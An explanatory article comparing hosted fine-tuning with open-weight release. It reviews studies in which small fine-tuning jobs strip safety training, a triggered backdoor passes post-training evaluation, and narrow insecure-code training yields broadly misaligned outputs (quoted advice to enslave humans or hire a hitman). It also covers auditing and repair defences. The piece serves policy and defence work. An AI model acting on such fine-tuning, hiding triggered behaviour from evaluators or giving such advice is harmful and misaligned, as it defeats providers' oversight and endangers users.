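# Offering fine-tuning through controlled APIs instead of releasing model weights

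## What hosted fine-tuning is, and the 2023 study that put its safety in doubt

Hosted fine-tuning is a service in which the developer of an AI model trains it further on a customer's data. The developer runs the training on its own servers, and the customer can use the adapted model but never receives a copy. The alternative is to publish the model so that anyone can download it and do the training themselves. Both approaches let outsiders adapt a model to their own purposes, but the developer keeps more control with hosted fine-tuning. People who work on AI safety and policy disagree about how much that control is worth.

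A developer can keep or release a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. If anyone can download them, the model is called open-weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most such models come without the training code and data, so "open-weight" fits them better than "open source", the name people often use.

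Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. The customer supplies examples that each pair an input with the desired reply, and training adjusts the model's weights to make such replies more likely. Before offering a model to customers, developers also adjust its weights in safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Most of the problems with hosted fine-tuning arise because the customer's training changes those same weights again.

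The job site Indeed is an example of why a firm would want the service. Indeed sends people messages that suggest vacancies, and it wanted each message to explain why the job suited the person. Its engineers first got good explanations from OpenAI's models by putting worked examples into every request, but this was expensive at Indeed's volume because OpenAI bills by the token, a fragment of text. According to OpenAI's account of the project, the two companies then fine-tuned a smaller model that performed about as well with 60% fewer tokens. When Indeed tested the new messages against its older ones, job seekers started 20% more applications. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reports that thousands of organisations fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models in the service's first eight months or so.

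### What the developer can still see, change and withdraw

Hosted fine-tuning falls between ordinary API access and downloadable weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open, and treated fine-tuning as a function that a developer could add to its API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists hosted fine-tuning as a separate step, just before downloadable weights. Every step before downloadable weights is structured access, meaning that people use the model through an interface the developer controls and nobody outside the developer's organization gets a copy.

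| Option | What the user can do | What the developer can see | What the developer can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use, through an app or API | Send requests and read the answers | Who uses the model, and for what | The model, its filters, usage limits, any user's access |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train a private version on their own examples | Also the training examples and the fine-tuned model | Also the training job and the fine-tuned model |
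| Downloadable weights | Run, copy, alter and share the model | Little or nothing once a copy runs on someone else's machine | Future versions only |

In the middle row, the developer can make two checks that are not possible in the other rows. It can inspect the customer's examples before training starts (data screening), and it can test the fine-tuned model before the customer may use it (post-training evaluation). These checks may not work, but a developer that has published its weights cannot impose them on anyone.

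A company that hosts fine-tuned models can also withdraw them, and OpenAI has done so for ordinary commercial reasons. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of retired products, set 23 October 2026 as the date on which customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo would stop working. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It will accept no new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027, even from active customers, and the remaining fine-tuned models will work only until their base models are retired.

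A developer cannot withdraw weights it has published. Sites that host models can take a copy down, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a motivated person can find the model elsewhere or may already have saved it. The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a fix and hope that people install it.

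Users may well prefer to run a model on their own hardware. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) list the benefits as privacy for sensitive data, freedom to fine-tune without restrictions, and assurance that the same version will still be available next year. They also note the drawback that nobody can observe a malicious user on a private machine.

The table doesn't show whether a model is still safe after fine-tuning. With that left out, hosted fine-tuning looks like a sensible middle course.

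### Ten examples and twenty cents

In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, with automated data screening as a safeguard (OpenAI, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*). Two months later, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published the first results from trying to break that model's safety training through its fine-tuning service (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They ran the same experiments on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, which they fine-tuned themselves.

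The reason to expect trouble is visible in what fine-tuning optimises. Write θ for the weights of the original model and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. Each example i has a standing instruction s, a user's message u and a desired reply a. Training looks for the Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

which is to say that it makes the desired replies as probable as it can. No term in the sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. If the refusals survive, they do so because the change happened to leave them alone.

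To measure how fine-tuning affects safety, Qi and colleagues wrote a test of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They gave each model the requests before and after fine-tuning, with the same system prompt both times, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Their main measure, the harmfulness rate, is the share of answers that got a 5.

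They then fine-tuned both models on ten harmful examples, none of which appeared in the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rose from 0.3% to 50.0%, and to about 80% with fifty examples or more. The GPT-3.5 Turbo job cost less than $0.20. The ten-example run updated Llama's weights only five times, while safety training had used thousands or millions of examples.

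Ten examples cannot have taught a model to help with 330 requests it had never seen. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a summary by the same researchers for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), draws the natural inference that the knowledge was already there and fine-tuning removed what had stopped the model from using it. On this view, safety training changes a model only superficially.

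A customer who could only upload data and choose the number of passes over it did at least as much damage as someone who had the weights. The two models differed in size and in many other ways, so the results don't show that the closed model was the weaker one. As far as the researchers could tell, none of their jobs triggered OpenAI's screening.

Better screening would have caught these examples. Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 grader gave the worst score to all of the hundred they showed it, whereas OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only about a fifth. So they also built a set of ten examples with no overtly harmful content, and none of the tools they tried, including the GPT-4 grader, flagged any of them. Ten passes over that set raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%, though three passes raised it to only 7.3%. Llama's rate reached 72.1%.

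The researchers acknowledge that these figures measure whether the model complies with harmful requests. A grade of 5 means that an answer clearly breaks the rules, but it doesn't measure how much harm a person could do with that answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo without its refusals was probably not very dangerous in 2023 and would be less so now. The experiment did show how little it took to undo the safety training, which matters more as the underlying model becomes more capable.

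### Harmless data, weaker refusals

The other half of the study concerned customers who don't intend to make a model less safe. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public datasets that teach a model to follow everyday instructions. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which does the same for questions about images. They made a single pass over each dataset, using the officially recommended settings for Llama, and every model became less safe.

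| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless) | not applicable | not applicable | 0% | 18.8% |

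*Share of 330 harmful requests that drew the most harmful grade of answer. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instruction.*

Fine-tuning on benign data weakens safety much less than fine-tuning on harmful data, but after training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst grade of answer to almost one harmful request in three. Refusals weakened most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, in both models and with all the datasets. Higher learning rates and smaller batches than the official guidance recommends generally weakened safety further. This is a small point in favour of hosting, since a provider can lock those settings for everyone.

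An honest customer may not notice that fine-tuning has made a model less safe. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for school pupils. The original model has a good safety record, the training data are harmless, and the tutor passes all the company's tests. But the company never tests whether the tutor would help with fraud, and a pupil later gets such help from it. The researchers doubt that current law makes clear who would be liable, because the fine-tuning may break the causal link to the original developer. They advise customers to invest in safety as if starting afresh, which is a lot to ask of a firm that bought a hosted service partly to avoid such work.

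It is less certain how far this applies to a firm like Indeed, because Alpaca and Dolly are broad collections of instructions and answers, and most businesses train on much narrower data. Later work suggests that narrow data can have the same effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often on Llama 2 and another open-weight model, Mistral, after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment classification or computer code. That paper treats the loss as forgetting, the familiar tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects other explanations from recent research: that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, that it resides in a small part of the weights, or that a model tends to revert towards what it learned in its much longer initial training. These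 explanations are compatible, and researchers have not settled on one.

Data screening can do little about any of this, because the data contains nothing for it to detect. Qi and colleagues tried two other remedies that a hosting provider could impose. One was to mix examples of proper refusals into the customer's data. When that data held a hundred harmful examples, adding a hundred refusals lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. With Alpaca, the rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7% at best. The model never returned to its original rate in either case.

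The other remedy was post-training evaluation. This should work well for the tutoring company, which has no reason to hide unsafe behaviour in its model, but it is a weaker defence against an attacker. The researchers produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that an evaluator would have passed without knowing its secret trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the standard test and 63.3% when requests contained the trigger.

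In September 2024, OpenAI shut down the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo used in the study, and Llama 2 is now several generations old. The researchers also told OpenAI about their findings before publication and expected that it might strengthen its defences, so the rates describe the service only as it was in 2023.

The problem they found has outlasted the models they tested. Developers had kept weights private partly because people with the weights can strip out the safety training, but the experiments showed that customers could do this without the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that the risk extends to any model that outsiders may fine-tune, open or closed, and the researchers came to think that a fine-tuning API narrows the gap between the two. This raises the question of what keeping the weights private protects, although the developer in these experiments still held the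 training examples, a record of who had submitted them, and the ability to shut down the resulting model.

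## The case for keeping fine-tuning behind an API

The case for hosted fine-tuning holds even if safeguards sometimes fail, because the provider gets several chances to catch misuse and can change its mind later. A developer that publishes its weights cannot reverse that decision, which it usually makes before anyone knows what people will do with the model.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) coined the term "structured access" for this approach, of which OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. The argument is that publishing a model's weights gives people both a file they can inspect and copy and a tool they can use, for example to write an essay or sort social media posts. A hosted service lets people use the tool while the developer keeps the file, so the developer can still set rules for using the model.

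Withholding part of a model release is a poor substitute for keeping the model behind an API. Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could generate no text without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online had full use of the model. Shevlane concludes that no amount of information about a model can enable only good uses of it. Recipients can also pass the information on to others.

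Structured access has to restrict modification, including fine-tuning, because rules about use mean little if a user can retrain the model to get round them. But Shevlane also wanted hosted services to offer some of the benefits of open source, and the freedom to modify is one of the main ones. As a compromise, the chapter suggests that customers propose changes and the developer vets them on safety and ethical grounds. Laboratories that make DNA to order already do something similar, since they have to screen orders for anything that could go into a weapon.

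When this was proposed, people at OpenAI reviewed each sensitive use of GPT-3, and the proposal can be read as calling for the same approach. Human review was unlikely to last once customers were training hundreds of thousands of models, and OpenAI automated the vetting.

### Why cheap fine-tuning makes released weights riskier

*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) adds a second argument, about cost. Training a large model from scratch is very expensive, but fine-tuning a downloaded one costs little, and the cost keeps falling. One technique the paper cites, low-rank adaptation, reduced the number of parameters to train in GPT-3 by a factor of about ten thousand with no apparent loss of quality. Combining it with lower-precision arithmetic cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15.

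One worked example is a small group that wants to carry out a chemical attack. In a simplified model, the group goes ahead if the benefit it expects, B, exceeds its cost, C. Cheaper fine-tuning does not change B, because the group's motive has nothing to do with AI. It lowers C if the group can fine-tune a downloaded model to teach its members what they don't know.

Cheaper fine-tuning also helps the states that try to stop such groups, which would push C back up, but Chan and colleagues expect this effect to be smaller. States struggle to trace attacks mainly because they lack sensors in the right places, and they struggle to punish attackers who are in another country, and a better model solves neither problem. So C falls overall, and an attack becomes worthwhile for some groups that would not have tried one before.

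This argument concerned future models, since Chan and colleagues thought the models of 2023 were of little help with chemical weapons. They were also unsure whether a group seeking such weapons could find the data to teach a model skills it lacked, but removing a model's safeguards looked extremely cheap.

One could object that training from scratch is getting cheaper too, so dangerous capabilities will spread whatever developers do with their weights. Chan and colleagues reply with a rough calculation. Suppose GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and that this cost halves every nine months. The number of months t until it reaches $1,000 solves

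10⁸ × 0.5^(t/9) = 10³

which gives t ≈ 150, or a little over twelve years. Governments could use that time to develop broad-spectrum antivirals or to strengthen liability law.

The delay lasts that long only if nobody publishes comparable weights in the meantime. By late 2025 Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had all released the weights of their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. If one company withholds its weights, the delay is therefore much shorter than calculated.

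Hosted fine-tuning has some of the same hazards as fine-tuning downloaded weights. Chan and colleagues note that it is easier for a beginner, because the provider supplies the code and computing power, and that it was already cheap in 2023. The provider can add safeguards such as data filters, but Chan and colleagues concede, citing Qi and colleagues, that such filters may be easy to get around.

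### One harmless job, check by check

Suppose a furniture retailer wants an assistant that always answers in German and in the firm's tone. OpenAI suggested both uses when it launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The retailer writes and uploads fifty sample exchanges, the number OpenAI recommends starting with in *Supervised fine-tuning*. OpenAI's minimum is ten, the same number of examples Qi and colleagues needed for their attack.

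Data screening comes first. In 2023 OpenAI screened customers' examples with its moderation tool and a second system built on GPT-4. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, checks for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the categories and pays nothing. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters elsewhere in Azure.

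The retailer's examples should easily pass the API provider's screening. If the retailer had downloaded an open-weight model instead, nobody outside the firm would have seen the examples. The firm might well prefer that, but so would someone with fifty harmful examples, because no provider could reject them.

OpenAI then runs the training. The retailer chooses a base model and a training method from OpenAI's list, and receives a model name to use in its requests. With downloaded weights, the retailer could use any training method. It could also combine models that other people had fine-tuned, perhaps one for German and one for customer service. Chan and colleagues expect the sharing of fine-tuned models to make oversight harder, because there would be more capable models and some of their makers would be anonymous.

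The post-training evaluation is probably the most useful check for an honest firm like this retailer. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, which include hate, harassment, sexual content, self-harm, violence and propaganda. An "illicit" category covers instructions for committing crimes, such as OpenAI's example of shoplifting. Each category has its own pass threshold. If the model misses any of them, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed, so that the customer can add training examples and try again. The retailer could therefore find out before deployment if training on fifty polite exchanges in German had made its assistant willing to explain shoplifting.

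These categories reflect ordinary content moderation concerns more than the chemical attack that worries Chan and colleagues. None is specifically about weapons or hacking, so dangerous help with either would presumably have to fall under "illicit" or under "advice", which covers guidance that breaks OpenAI's policies. The guide gives no figures for the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the test is. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

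Microsoft tests the finished model by simulating a conversation with it, using the same four categories as for the data. If the model produces harmful content too often, the customer cannot deploy it and doesn't pay for the training. Microsoft keeps only the pass-or-fail result. Fixed thresholds can hinder legitimate work, though. A crime fiction publisher's model might fail on violence, and the publisher could not change the threshold. With downloaded weights, the publisher could train whatever it wanted. A customer with downloaded weights could still test its own model, but nobody could require it to.

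Once the assistant is on the website, the provider can monitor how people use it. OpenAI said in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it monitored the use of fine-tuned models and kept running automated safety tests on them. Its more detailed account of what happens after a warning sign covers GPT-5 models, which the public cannot fine-tune, so it is better evidence of what a provider can do than of what would happen to this retailer.

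For those models, OpenAI sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if it continues, usually for more than seven days. A firm can reduce the risk of losing access by attaching an anonymous identifier to each of its users. Then, if a shopper asks a furniture store's assistant about nerve agents, OpenAI can delay the answers while it runs further checks, or block that shopper without cutting off the firm. For now, it may use such blocks against suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It has no way to unblock an individual identifier, even one it blocked by mistake.

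If the assistant ran on the retailer's own machines, only the retailer would see the shopper's question. If the retailer misused the model, the original developer couldn't cut off access by closing an account. It might be able to sue for breach of its licence if it found out, but the model would keep working in the meantime.

### OpenAI's service from launch to closure

OpenAI announced only one of these checks, data screening, when it launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. It announced the continuing safety tests and the monitoring of use when it opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to all paying developers on 20 August 2024. The attack by Qi and colleagues, published between the two launches, may be why OpenAI added more checks, although the 2024 announcement does not say so.

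In 2025 OpenAI also opened reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to organisations that had verified their identity, as Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* reported. The customer supplies questions and a grader, a program that scores the model's answers. The platform generates several answers to each question, scores them and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

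OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a fictional company that wants a model to answer questions about its security arrangements. Half of each score depends on whether the model correctly says that the company's policy covers the point, and a second model scores the explanation for the other half. OpenAI screens the customer's training and test sets when the job starts. But with this method, the examples alone don't show what the model will learn, because the scoring system, or grader, determines which answers training rewards. A thorough screen would therefore have to cover the grader too.

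OpenAI never opened the GPT-5 family to public fine-tuning. Its guides listed only three versions of GPT-4.1 for training on examples and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the platform in stages. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access that day. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July, leaving only active customers until the final date in January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning should have ended by then, because OpenAI scheduled o4-mini for retirement on 23 October 2026.

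OpenAI explained its decision to shut down self-serve fine-tuning in an email to developers. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company as saying that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". OpenAI was therefore seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for managing AI agents without retraining them, so this explanation suited the publisher.

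The explanation is still plausible. At the 2023 launch, OpenAI recommended fine-tuning for following instructions, reliable formatting and a consistent tone, which a good prompt can now often achieve. The furniture retailer could probably just ask for German. Some customers suspected other reasons. One wondered in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* whether OpenAI wanted to save money, and another suggested in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that it was short of computing power, but neither offered evidence.

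Some demand remains. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that makes AI monitoring tools. Voss thinks a few specialised firms, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, are training models more than ever, while most others have moved their effort into prompts, tools and tests. These specialised firms have their own machine-learning teams and hardware, so they have less need for a beginner-friendly service.

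### What other companies offer

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how eight companies handled their weights and fine-tuning. It took one leading model from each.

| Company | Leading model | Its weights | Hosted fine-tuning that the institute listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Private | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Bedrock |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Private | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini |
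| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Private | Gemini 2.5 Pro and four smaller Gemini models, through Vertex AI |
| xAI | Grok-4 | Private | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3-Max | Private | None |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Published | None |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Published | None |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | Published | None |

Google was the only company on this list that let customers fine-tune its leading closed model. Anthropic and OpenAI offered fine-tuning only on older or smaller models. Whatever their reasons, this restriction works as a safeguard, because an attacker who removes a weaker model's refusals ends up with a less capable model. However, customers who need the best model cannot adapt it.

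OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba had also published the weights of some less capable models. For every company with published weights, the Future of Life Institute recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards", meaning safeguards built into the weights and intended to survive later fine-tuning. It noted that Anthropic and Google had safety mitigations in place for their hosted services, but did not judge how well they worked. The institute had written the same about OpenAI in July 2025, but left it out of the later version. The omission is not strong evidence that OpenAI lacks such mitigations, since its own guide describes a safety test that can block a model.

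The other hosts did not immediately follow OpenAI out of the market. In February, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing customers could keep training those two models on Microsoft's platform, and that hundreds of customers were using fine-tuned versions. In May, Sawers reported that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Vertex AI and Claude through Bedrock.

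### Who gets to decide

In all these services, a company decides which models customers may adapt, for what purposes and for how long. Critics object that this concentrates power in firms with a commercial interest in those decisions. Shevlane takes the objection seriously but argues that the company need not make the final decision. Governments could set rules for access, much as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. An independent organisation could also host many developers' models and set common standards, which would help university laboratories that cannot afford to run their own service.

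Shevlane also doubts that publishing weights spreads power in the way people assume. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say in how others use it. If democratic control means deciding together how to use a technology, publishing the weights makes it harder, because no common rule can then bind all the users. The benefits also do not necessarily go to the weak. A boss may be able to put an employee under AI surveillance, but the employee cannot do the same to the boss.

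This is a good reply to the claim that open weights are inherently democratic, but it is weaker against the practical complaint that a central provider is unlikely to match some benefits of downloadable models. Chan and colleagues list such benefits even though they are wary of these models. A developer will probably never make separate versions for hundreds of minority languages, but speakers of those languages can fine-tune a downloaded model themselves. Civil society groups could also fine-tune models to fact-check the media, and researchers need to alter models freely to study them.

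The public oversight that Shevlane describes was a proposal in 2022, and it played no visible part when OpenAI ended its service. OpenAI told customers of the closure by email, eight months before the last date for new jobs. A firm that had built its product on downloaded weights could keep training after 6 January without anyone's permission.

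## The case that a fine-tuning API gives away much of a closed model's safety

Peter Henderson, Xiangyu Qi and five co-authors wrote a policy brief based on the 2023 experiments, which Stanford HAI published on 8 January 2024. Policymakers were then considering export controls and other limits on open-weight models, partly for safety reasons. Henderson and his colleagues thought it was a mistake to single out open-weight models, because customers could fine-tune most closed models too.

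The argument starts from the companies' own defence of closed models. OpenAI had argued that GPT-3.5 was not high-risk as long as its provider ruled out high-risk uses, checked for misuse and took reasonable precautions. Safety training is one such precaution. If a company then sells fine-tuning that lets customers undo that training, even by accident, it undermines its own defence.

Stanford HAI's brief therefore recommends that policymakers oversee how people use models, and how developers share information and reduce risks, instead of sorting models into open and closed. It says providers should warn customers that safety training may not survive fine-tuning, and policymakers should encourage developers to share their safety tools so that customers can restore the protections afterwards. Most companies keep these tools private, even when they publish the model. The brief also recommends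 guidelines and legal protection for researchers who test models for weaknesses. Some of these researchers had published detailed instructions for cyberattacks.

The brief inconsistently describes the risks of a closed model with fine-tuning as "much closer to" those of an open model, then as "similar", and finally as "the same". The experiments support only the first description. They showed that removing refusals was about as cheap for both kinds of model, but they did not test what a provider could do afterwards. Overseeing use is also much easier when a provider hosts the model, so the brief's main recommendation depends partly on a difference between open and closed models that the brief plays down.

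### Whether to withhold the strongest models

The same evidence could support the stricter conclusion that companies should not offer fine-tuning of their strongest models at all. The brief does not go that far and instead calls for investment in better defences. The main support for withholding fine-tuning comes from company practice. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning of their leading models, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety.

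The argument is that if a developer cannot stop some customers from removing a model's refusals, it should offer fine-tuning only on models it would be willing to deploy without refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo would probably have met that standard in 2023, but the leading models of 2026 might not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Meta rated its Muse Spark model "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, and "moderate or lower" with them. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.7 needed strong protections because of what it could contribute to work on biological weapons.

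However, a provider can also protect a model with filters on requests and answers. These are separate from the weights, so a customer's training doesn't change them. The case for withholding a strong model is weaker if these filters can contain it even without its refusals.

*Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, gives the usual reply to both conclusions, which is that the provider can still see who is using the model and can restrict or withdraw it. This is a good answer to the claim that the risks are the same. Someone who uses a hosted model for fraud or harassment has to keep sending it requests through an account, and the provider can end the abuse by closing the account. Customers could lose some privacy, though, because according to the brief, better defences for closed models may require companies to inspect all customer data automatically.

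The reply is less convincing against the case for withholding weights. If a model gives someone the missing step in making a weapon, withdrawing the model afterwards doesn't take back the answer. To prevent harms of that kind, the provider has to stop the model before the customer gets it or block the answer as the model produces it. The checks before deployment therefore matter a good deal, and since 2023 several groups of researchers have got harmful fine-tuning jobs past them.

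### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Some fine-tuning also changes behaviour that neither the customer nor the provider may think to test. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, an effect they called "emergent misalignment". Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extended the work in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

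The training data consisted of 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each, a user asked for help and the reply contained code with a security flaw that it did not mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on tasks it had not seen. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones.

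The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to these questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. If more capable models are more susceptible, that is a modest argument for withholding them from customers.

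To find the cause, Betley and colleagues trained comparison models on secure code, on harmful requests with compliant answers, and on the same insecure code but with the user openly asking for it, for instance to teach a class. None of these models misbehaved in a similar way. The researchers hypothesise that the model learns from the intent the replies seem to show, and that secretly giving a user insecure code looks malicious.

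Both of the provider's checks could miss such a model. The data contain flawed code, which a filter for violence or hate is not designed to catch. The finished model usually still refuses openly harmful requests, so it could do well on a refusal test. The researchers also made a version that misbehaved only when a message contained a particular trigger.

An honest company is unlikely to produce this effect with a few careless examples. Betley and colleagues cite another group's finding that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Most of the datasets so far have also been at least partly synthetic. But training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports also produced misaligned answers, up to 40% of the time. Betley and colleagues caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in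 practice.

### An auditor that investigates the finished model

Unlike a fixed test, which puts the same questions to every model, an auditor can read the customer's data and decide what to ask. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built such an auditor from Claude Sonnet 4. It could read and summarise the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, write code, run the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study, and adapt those requests to test for a suspected attack. It ended each audit by giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

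The researchers audited eight hostile models and five harmless ones, all of which had been fine-tuned through OpenAI's service and had passed OpenAI's own checks. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of more than 1,400 audits.

| What the auditor could use | Hostile audits caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models only | 1.4% |
| The standard 330-request test only | 19.4% |
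| The training data only | 23.1% |
| All its tools | 56.2% |

The full set of tools caught nearly three times as many hostile jobs as the standard test alone. It caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time and could often explain how the attack worked. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still often get past it. Their own attempts to distract the auditor failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

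The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only five harmless models, each audited 20 times. In 100 audits, a 1% rate is a single false alarm, and real customers would submit thousands of different kinds of job. Some of the high scores for harmless models were also partly justified. A model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. The auditor had found a real weakness, although blocking the model would inconvenience a customer who had done nothing wrong.

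One improvement was to run ten audits and have another agent review them. When the agents could examine only the data and the models, this caught 49.4% of hostile jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor using the same tools. But it takes much more computation per job.

### Repairing the model instead of rejecting it

A provider could also restore a model's refusals after every fine-tuning job, without first deciding which customers are hostile. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) did this by training each fine-tuned model for ten passes on a single example, in which a user asks how to get round a security system and the model declines. For GPT-4.1 they used ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI accepts.

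| Model | Customer's training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100 harmful examples | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Summaries of conversations (harmless) | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Database queries (harmless) | 0.0% | 12.4% | 0.0% |

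*Share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse.*

The repaired models did their new tasks almost as well as before. GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell only from 100.0 to 99.8. These results are much better than those Qi and colleagues got by mixing refusals into the customer's data. However, Mistral and Qwen improved only to slightly below their original rates, which were already high.

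Zhang and colleagues explain the result by looking at the gradient, the direction in which a training example pushes the weights. They split the gradient of a refusal example into separate components with sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, and measured how much of it the k largest account for:

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

With k = 20, the figure was between 86% and 95% in the four open-weight models examined. A single refusal also pushed the weights in much the same directions as a large batch of refusals, and harmful examples pushed them in nearly the opposite directions. So refusals seem to depend on a small number of directions in the weights, which would explain why a few examples are enough to restore them.

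This is a strong argument for hosting, because a provider can apply the repair to every model before the customer gets it, while an attacker with downloaded weights would skip it. But the tests mostly measured whether models refuse harmful requests, so they don't show that the repair would fix emergent misalignment, in which a model can keep refusing such requests and still give malicious advice. The researchers tried some hostile datasets, including ones with hidden triggers, but left for future work how to defend against attackers who adapt to the repair.

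A provider would probably need to combine several defences. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that act before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

### Ten hostile jobs among ten thousand

Even a fairly accurate audit will mostly flag harmless jobs if hostile ones are rare. As an illustration, suppose that customers submit 10,000 jobs and that 10 are hostile. Suppose also that the audit catches half of the hostile jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is close to what Egler and colleagues measured. Then:

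- hostile jobs flagged: 10 × 0.5 = 5
- harmless jobs flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100
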